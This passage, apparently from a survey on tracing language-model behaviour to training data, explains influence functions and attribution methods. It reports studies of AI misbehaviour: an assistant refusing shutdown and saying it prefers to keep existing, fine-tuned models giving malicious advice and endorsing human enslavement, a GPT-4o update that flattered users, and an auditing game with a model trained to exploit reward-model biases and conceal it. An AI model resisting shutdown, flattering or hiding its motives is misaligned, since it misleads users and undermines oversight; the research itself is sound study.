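The search also misses sources that use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke the match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top.

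Searching by meaning avoids this problem. The developers of the model Steerling look for training passages whose vectors resemble the output's vector. Their paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), calls this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". A training passage can be similar in meaning to the output without having influenced it.

### Influence functions

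Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017.

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss. Each example still pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss, but the pulls cancel out. If we now give one example z a small extra weight ε, its pull is too strong, and the weights move until the pulls balance again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which is how quickly the opposing pull grows as the weights leave the minimum. The weights change by approximately

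−ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss. H is a matrix of curvatures called the Hessian, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is like dividing by the curvature. To find the effect on some measure f of the output, such as the score of "Canberra" minus the score of "Sydney", we also need the gradient of f:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Multiplying the influence by ε gives the estimated change in f. With N training examples, adding a second copy of z means setting ε to 1/N, and removing z means setting it to −1/N.

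A model with one weight, θ, shows how this works. Suppose its training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the loss on each example z is (θ − z)², and its output is f = 2θ. The average loss is lowest when θ is 3, the mean of the four numbers, so the output is 6. For the example 6, the gradient of the loss is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6. The curvature is 2, and the gradient of f is also 2. The influence is therefore

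−2 × ½ × (−6) = 6.

Removing the example should change the output by 6 × (−¼) = −1.5, from 6 to 4.5. If we retrain on 1, 2 and 3, θ becomes 2 and the output becomes 4. The estimate is too small because the formula is meant for tiny changes in the data, and we removed a quarter of it. With 1,000 examples and the same mean, the estimated change would be −0.006000 and the true change −0.006006.

This calculation is much harder for language models, because H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that treats each layer separately, and considered only the weights in the MLPs. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, while the largest network previously studied this way had 300 million.

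A more basic problem is that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. The pulls then don't cancel out, and the weights have no single new balance to move to. Grosse and colleagues explain that the formula instead approximates how the finished weights would shift to fit one example better while staying close to their current values and keeping the model's outputs on the training data much the same. They expect this to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of a circuit. Their estimates matched this shift well, but they did not test them against retraining.

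### How influential examples changed with model size

In one output that Grosse and colleagues examined, an AI assistant was asked to consent to being shut down. It refused and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One concerned an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

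For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with a crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. Both shared few words with the assistant's reply but had a similar theme. Grosse and colleagues found the same trend in other outputs, including programming and mathematics. For simple factual questions, however, the most influential passages often contained the needed fact, whatever the model's size.

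They concluded that the assistant's behaviour in such role-playing came from imitating similar behaviour in the training text rather than from sophisticated planning. The passages support imitation as the source. But a model could learn from stories to resist shutdown and then plan how to do it, so finding the source in the training text doesn't show what the finished model computes. The models they analysed were also smaller than the assistant and had not gone through its later training. Their results therefore concern how a model could learn to produce such a refusal, not why this assistant refused instead of consenting.

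The influence was also spread over many passages. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by e, or about 2.7. For the eight outputs with plotted influence scores, no passage reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. Raising a reply's probability from one in a million to one in two would take a total influence of about 13, or more than 130 passages at 0.1 each. The top few passages are therefore examples of what influenced the reply, but they account for very little of the total influence.

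A training passage significantly influenced the output only when words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. If this holds generally, training on "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would do little to help a model complete "The capital of Australia is", although a person who learned the fact from the first sentence could easily complete the second.

### Do the scores find the right examples?

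Later tests have given mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached a minimum. Their more fundamental objection was that a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

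An example can also score highly for the wrong reason. If texts about Australian politics often mention cricket, a search for the texts that taught a model about politics may find texts about cricket. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested for this by training models under controlled conditions. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for. The results depended on the property, the model's size and the version of the method.

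How attribution methods compare with text search depends heavily on what researchers count as success. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark for fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. The researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and select the facts that it gets right only after fine-tuning. A method succeeds if it retrieves abstracts that express those facts. This favours text search, because an abstract can express a fact without being the one the model learned it from. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a text search method that doesn't use the model, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

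### Retraining and the run that actually happened

Researchers can test an attribution directly by removing the examples, retraining the model and comparing the outputs. Doing this for each example separately would take one training run per example. Datamodels, a method that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2022, uses fewer runs. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a simple formula that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its subset.

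Randomness limits how well any such prediction can do. Suppose that three models trained without the travel guide, each with a different seed, give "Canberra" probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The best single prediction is 0.6, and it is still wrong for two of the three. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the expected error accordingly:

average of (prediction − output)² = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs.

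A better method can reduce only the first term. The second comes from random choices in training, and no choice of data can account for it when averaged over training runs.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the random choices, which are the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that only how much each example counts can vary. They then work backwards through the training run. At each step, they calculate how much each example in the batch changed the weights and how that change affected the output through all the later steps. Adding up these contributions gives the exact influence of each example and doesn't require assuming that training reached a minimum.

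The researchers tested the method by dropping a random 1% of the data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the predicted loss with the actual loss over many such subsets. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on examples of instructions and answers, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. Predictions got worse as the researchers dropped more data, up to 20%, because the method assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change, as in the example with one weight.

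These are the best results so far for a single run, but they are limited. The Gemma test concerned fine-tuning, so it can't show where the model got the knowledge it had before fine-tuning. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in how much an example counts have steady, predictable effects, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. The researchers often got around this by treating the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

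The amount of computing is another obstacle. Each output requires about three to five times as much as training the model did. For the image classifier, this was 15 minutes on one chip. For a model that took three months to train, explaining one output would take nine to fifteen months on the same computers. The approximate methods require a lot of computing at the start but can then handle many outputs with little computing for each.

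### Tracing an internal concept to the data

Influence scores for one reply tend to find texts that share its incidental details. If researchers have found a direction in the activations that represents a concept, they can instead look for the data that strengthened the concept. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do this by changing the measure f in the influence formula to

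f = v · a(x),

where a(x) is the model's activation on a test prompt x and v is the direction, which might come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The rest of the formula stays essentially the same.

Their main experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They used four datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in maths. They scored every example by its influence on a direction for "evil", removed the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned the model again. Another language model then rated the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

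Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the ratings, and training only on those examples raised them. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced a rating near 1, while training on a small subset with high scores produced ratings about ten times as high. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. These experiments are stronger evidence than a list of plausible examples because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect. But they tested groups of examples, so they don't confirm any single example's score.

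The two methods also found different kinds of text for the same reply. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence pointed to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, most of them from the bad half of the data.

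Kowal and colleagues also tried two shortcuts that skip the Hessian:

| Method | What it measures for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on a particular reply | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the concept's activation | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | How much more the example's answer activates the concept than the model's own answer does | 142 seconds |
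| Vector filter | How strongly the example activates the concept | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two exclude computing the inverse Hessian. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which don't look evil even though they can make a model behave worse. But it did best on a real collection of conversations between people and assistants. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8.

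The filter uses the original model's activations and doesn't estimate how an example would change the weights. Its success here shows that a method can clean data well without explaining each example's effect on the model. For explaining how training led to an output, the more compute-intensive methods are closer to what we need, at least when the harmful data don't resemble the harm they cause.

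Concept Influence combines the two kinds of explanation, since the direction describes part of the finished model and the scores describe where that part came from. Both the direction and the scores can be wrong. If the direction accompanies harmful answers but does not help cause them, the method will trace the origin of the wrong thing, so researchers also need the interventions described earlier to check for this. A later section describes a case in which internal readings helped developers trace a behaviour to faulty data.

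Others have applied the same idea to different parts of a model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces units such as attention heads to training examples, then changes the data to test how those examples affect the formation of circuits. This can link a circuit to particular examples, rather than only to the point in training when a head appears. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a set of learned rules that describe behaviour in terms of sparse-autoencoder features, so researchers don't have to identify a circuit first.

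### When no small set of examples is responsible

Outsiders can't use most of these methods on commercial models, because they have neither the data nor the weights. Developers have both, but must still choose how much data to search. For most of their results, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million 512-token passages, or about 5 billion tokens, which is roughly a thousandth of what OLMoTrace searches. They acknowledge that they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they found.

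Even a perfect search might not produce a short list. If 10,000 documents give the capital of Australia, removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, so each would have an influence close to zero. Removing all 10,000 would show that the model learned the answer from them. Adding up their individual influences may not predict the effect of removing them all, because each document matters more as the others are removed. The same problem arose with redundant clues in a prompt.

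Researchers can sometimes get a useful answer by removing a whole category of data. Kowal and colleagues removed groups of examples that activated the same sparse-autoencoder feature. Using Concept Influence again changed the model's evil rating more than using ordinary influence functions. This approach works only if the category can be separated from everything else the model needs to learn. Writing grammatical English, for example, depends on nearly all the English text in the training data. A model trained without that text would differ in so many ways that its failure to write a particular sentence would explain very little.

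## Behaviours explained both from the inside and from training

Removing a category of data and retraining can show that a behaviour came from that data, but not how the finished model produces it. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that training data attribution traces a behaviour to data without accounting for the model's internal computation. For a few behaviours, researchers now have evidence both of where the behaviour came from in training and of how the model produces it, so we can compare what each explanation predicts and what developers would change based on it.

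### Why training leads models to invent facts

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date each time.

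In the first stage of training, a model learns to match the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does this well will still make errors, even if every statement in the text is true. They prove this by comparing the task of producing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones.

Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid, and E the set of plausible errors. Let p(x) be the probability of a statement in the distribution that the training text comes from, and p̂(x) the probability that the model gives it. We can use the model as a sorter by accepting a statement if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. To test the sorter, we give it an equal mix of statements from p and random errors. If it sorts a share m of them wrongly, then

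error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are errors. If A is the set of statements the sorter accepts, δ is the difference between how often the model's statements fall in A and how often statements from p do.

Because half the test statements come from p and half are errors, 2m is the share of p that the sorter rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the rate at which the model outputs accepted errors. The share of p that the sorter rejects differs by at most δ from the share of the model's own statements that it rejects. Some of those rejected statements are errors, and the rest are valid statements with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, which add up to at most |V|/|E|. The accepted and rejected errors together make up the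 model's error rate, so 2m is at most that rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

Suppose the statements are the birthdays of 1,000 people who come up equally often. There are 1,000 correct dates and 364,000 wrong ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its guesses for the other 200 people evenly over the year. The sorter rejects the 200 correct dates that the model doesn't know and makes no other mistakes, so m is 0.1. Since δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 0.2 − 0.003, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

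If the model instead answered "I don't know" about those 200 people, it would make no errors. But all of its statements would then fall in A, compared with 80% of the statements from p, so δ would be 0.2 and the formula would no longer imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss, ignoring its sign, when we scale all the model's probabilities in A up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, a small change of scale would lower the loss, so the first stage of training tends to reduce δ and discourages the model from answering this way. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a limited sense. It makes errors because it matches the training text well but doesn't know all the facts.

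For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data provides an estimate of how many the model doesn't know. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. With N training examples, of which a share s concern a question that appears only once with an answer, the minimum error rate is, with at least 99% probability,

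s − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and each birthday question has 364 wrong answers, a model with a δ of zero will be wrong at least about 18% of the time.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a similar result for a setting without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) separates that paper's conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from its conclusion that the model's hallucination rate is close to the probability of facts missing from its training data.

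Some errors have causes other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3", though there is only one. The model receives tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers try to reduce hallucinations in later training, but they also want high scores on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer therefore gets 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way.

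They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. For a model with confidence c, the expected score of an answer is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and the model that is 30% sure would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing.

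Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading concerns incentives, and they did not retrain a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less. A benchmark also affects a model only if developers train for it or use it to choose between versions. But the argument explains why adding a few hallucination tests may not help while most other tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues also reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

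### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

The training explanation predicts how often a model will be wrong about a class of facts, but not whether it will guess or decline when asked about a particular person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) addressed this question in *Do I Know This Entity?* by using sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that distinguish athletes, films and other entities it recognises from those it doesn't. Shifting the activations along these directions changed whether a chat model refused to answer. The directions also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the last token.

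In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to answer the same question about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin". Their attribution graphs indicated that features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress these default features. To test this, the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, and the model answered that he plays chess. Inhibiting the features for unfamiliar names or for declining to answer also led it to invent a sport.

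The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, its answer was a well-known paper he didn't write. They suggest that features for familiar names suppressed the refusal, even though the model lacked the information to answer correctly. Since attribution graphs omit inactive features, a graph of this answer would leave out the suppressed refusal features.

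The training explanation and the internal one suggest different repairs:

| | Training explanation | Internal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | How often the model will be wrong about a class of facts | Whether the model will attempt an answer about a particular name |
| What to change | The scoring that makes guessing worthwhile | The signals that suppress a refusal, so that they depend on knowing the answer and not just the name |

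Both explanations imply that models learn to decline mostly in later training. The first stage does little to make a model say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the version of the model from before chat training, yet the directions they found also affected the chat model's refusals. This suggests that chat training put an existing ability to recognise names to a new use.

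If both explanations are right, the riskiest questions are about rare facts tied to familiar names. Suppose the training text mentions a politician 10,000 times but gives her birthday once, and mentions a shopkeeper only once, in an obituary that gives his birthday. Both birthdays count as facts that appear once, but the model is more likely to decline the question about the shopkeeper because it doesn't recognise his name.

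Either explanation alone could mislead a developer. Strengthening the refusal features would reduce invented answers, but it would also make the model decline questions it could have answered, and would teach it no facts. Someone who knew only the statistical result might conclude that a chat model has to guess about rare facts, although the proof shows only that calibrated models must make errors. It is still unclear how familiar a name has to be before it suppresses a refusal, or how training sets that threshold. The mechanism also doesn't explain the letter-counting errors, which involve no unfamiliar name.

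### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued for enslaving humans. Betley's team had discovered emergent misalignment, which Kowal and colleagues later used to test their method for tracing concepts to training data.

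*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the control experiments. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the data presented it as educational material. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It also mattered whether the answers sabotaged the user or helped with a legitimate request.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Each model then answered eight of Betley's open-ended questions 30 times each, and another model graded the answers. Between 17% and 35% were coherent but misaligned. For models trained on good answers from the same fields, at most one answer in 240 was coherent but misaligned.

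The models in these experiments differed only in their fine-tuning data, so the difference in data caused the difference in their later behaviour. But requests for Python code contain nothing about enslaving people, so the data alone don't explain why the model generalised in this direction.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first tested how general the effect was. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly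 larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, without showing it any examples. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers took the result as a sign that the model already represented something like a misaligned character, which the reward could strengthen. Some of the trained models' chains of thought mentioned such characters, including a "bad boy persona".

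Researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's original training text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers. They then steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

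The most effective feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was normally active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Several other features were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and inhibiting it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

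In Wang and colleagues' explanation, the model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss. These characters also do other bad things, so the model starts to misbehave in conversations unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

A single persona doesn't explain all of the models' faults. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual mistakes, while steering with one of the sarcasm features could increase them. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Wang and colleagues suggest that tracing circuits may be necessary to explain how the features work together.

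### Detecting and repairing the misalignment

The persona features changed before the model's behaviour did. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5% was bad and the usual test found no misalignment, so a developer looking only at answers would have missed the change.

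Further training also repaired the model. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, because of a single ambiguous answer. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the original fault had nothing to do with health.

After the repair training, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice, which was unrelated to code, mainly stopped the misalignment from spreading and removed less of the original habit. On a wider set of tests, some other faults had not returned to their normal level after 180 steps.

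These results fit the persona explanation, since good advice in any field should strengthen the ordinary assistant and weaken the malicious characters. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that a successful change to the training data doesn't confirm the explanation that motivated it. The repair might have worked by restoring the original model's habits in some other way. The steering tests provide more direct evidence that the persona features matter.

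### Where do the personas come from?

Vetter and colleagues tested whether these findings hold for open models and looked for the personas' origin. They chose 126 features whose activity had changed during fine-tuning and whose labels suggested a link to misbehaviour or safety. Steering with 25 of them made the well-behaved models misaligned. One feature in Gemma 3 27B was normally active on prompts that try to turn an assistant "evil". Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect.

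The rise in a feature's activity during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly the feature would affect behaviour, so it was poor evidence of a cause on its own. Some of the features best at producing misalignment were bad at removing it. As with the patching experiments on GPT-2, a feature can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed also reduced misalignment. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers in the medical model from 27.5% to 1.25%.

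The models' developers have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages from an open collection instead. The pages that most strongly activated the harmful features often described villains, domination or manipulation, though features for sarcasm activated on pages about many subjects. If these pages resemble the text from which the models learned the personas, fine-tuning on the pages might bring the personas back.

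Fine-tuning on the human-written pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. Vetter and colleagues turned the pages into questions and answers, changing as little of the text as possible, and trained the models on them. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of its answers incoherent. Pages found with a feature in one Gemma model also worked on the other.

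The content of the pages was only part of the cause. When GPT-4o mini based its questions and answers on random web pages, Gemma 3's rate was still 4.0%. Gemma 2's rate was 3.8% with random pages and 6.3% with the pages about villains and the like. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content caused most of the effect, but these figures support that conclusion only for Gemma 3.

The findings suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. It is unclear whether the synthetic answers worked better because of their format or because another model had written them. The search also identified pages that activate a feature, but the model may not have learned the feature from those pages. To find out, researchers would have to remove such pages from the original training data and retrain the model, which was beyond the team's computing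 budget.

Training on wrong advice about cars has a similar effect to training on insecure code, but a developer without the internal evidence might conclude that insecure code teaches a model to want power, and filter out only bad code. Fine-tuning on fiction with villains did not reliably make a model misaligned, so a developer who had not seen the fine-tuning experiments might blame the villains and remove them from the training text needlessly.

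### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The post gives a historical explanation of this fault in a model that hundreds of millions of people were using.

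The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as writing that its changes had weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an invented example of how this can happen, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main reward counts, training favours the honest reply. With a weight of 60% on the main reward and 40% on user ratings, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the honest reply still scores higher on the main reward.

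OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The company released the update after it did well in trials with users. If users reward flattery, such trials are a poor check on it, because they depend on much the same preferences as the ratings that helped cause the problem.

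Withdrawing the update restored the earlier model but didn't show which part of the update had caused the flattery. Testing OpenAI's explanation would require repeating the training without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared, which outsiders can't do. The explanation also doesn't cover what changed inside the model. Training might have strengthened a feature for praise, weakened one for disagreement, or changed how the model judges what a user wants. Knowing which of these happened would help explain a particular flattering reply, and might help developers notice the same change before another release.

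### A reward for goblins

OpenAI later traced a less serious habit to its training. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, in The Decoder, reports that the company's models mentioned goblins 175% more often after GPT-5.1 launched. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

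This pattern pointed to the Nerdy setting, which could have caused it in two ways. The setting added an instruction to the prompt calling for playful language, and OpenAI had also trained the model to adopt the personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the company used its coding agent to compare training outputs with and without words such as "goblin". One reward scored outputs that mentioned these creatures higher than otherwise similar outputs that didn't.

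The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy instruction, so the prompt could not have been the whole cause. OpenAI attributes the spread to later training that reinforced the rewarded style. It withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. The comparison of scores is good evidence that training favoured the habit, but it doesn't show what makes the finished model mention a goblin when nobody has asked for playful language.

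### From internal readings to faulty data

In another case, researchers examined a model's internal states first and its training data afterwards. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined these replies with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into written descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as someone whose first language was not English.

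In one conversation that mentioned vodka, references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model began to use it, and hardly ever referred to other foreign languages.

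Because the model chose a language with so little evidence, the researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data. If somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, small signs of the user's native language would be the only way to predict the answer's language. Training on such pairs would teach a model to detect those signs. They later found data that matched this description.

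The internal and historical explanations fit together well here, but the evidence linking them is incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the data corroborated their hypothesis. In its summary of the work, Anthropic goes further and states that the data caused the behaviour. To confirm that, the company would have to remove or correct the data, repeat the fine-tuning and check whether the language switching stopped. The researchers do not report such a test.

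The internal readings still helped the researchers work out what to look for. A search for Russian text would have found a lot of harmless data, and the output alone did not suggest that the prompts were translations. The data explain why the model gave so much weight to a user's native language, which the internal readings could not. For a developer, the practical fix is to correct the translated pairs, because suppressing "Russian" in the activations would leave the same fault in other languages.

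Knowing where to look also mattered in the auditing game, in which AI agents searched for a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. To create this motive, the researchers first trained the model on text about an invented scientific paper, which described 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

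Some of the agents could search the training data. Those with only the text from the first stage of training did better than those with all the data, because agents with all the data tended to assume that the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. Agents with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Descriptions of the model's activations did not help these agents, but they raised the success rate of agents with all the data. The descriptions helped the agents connect an odd habit to the motive behind it, but did not help them find significantly more habits.
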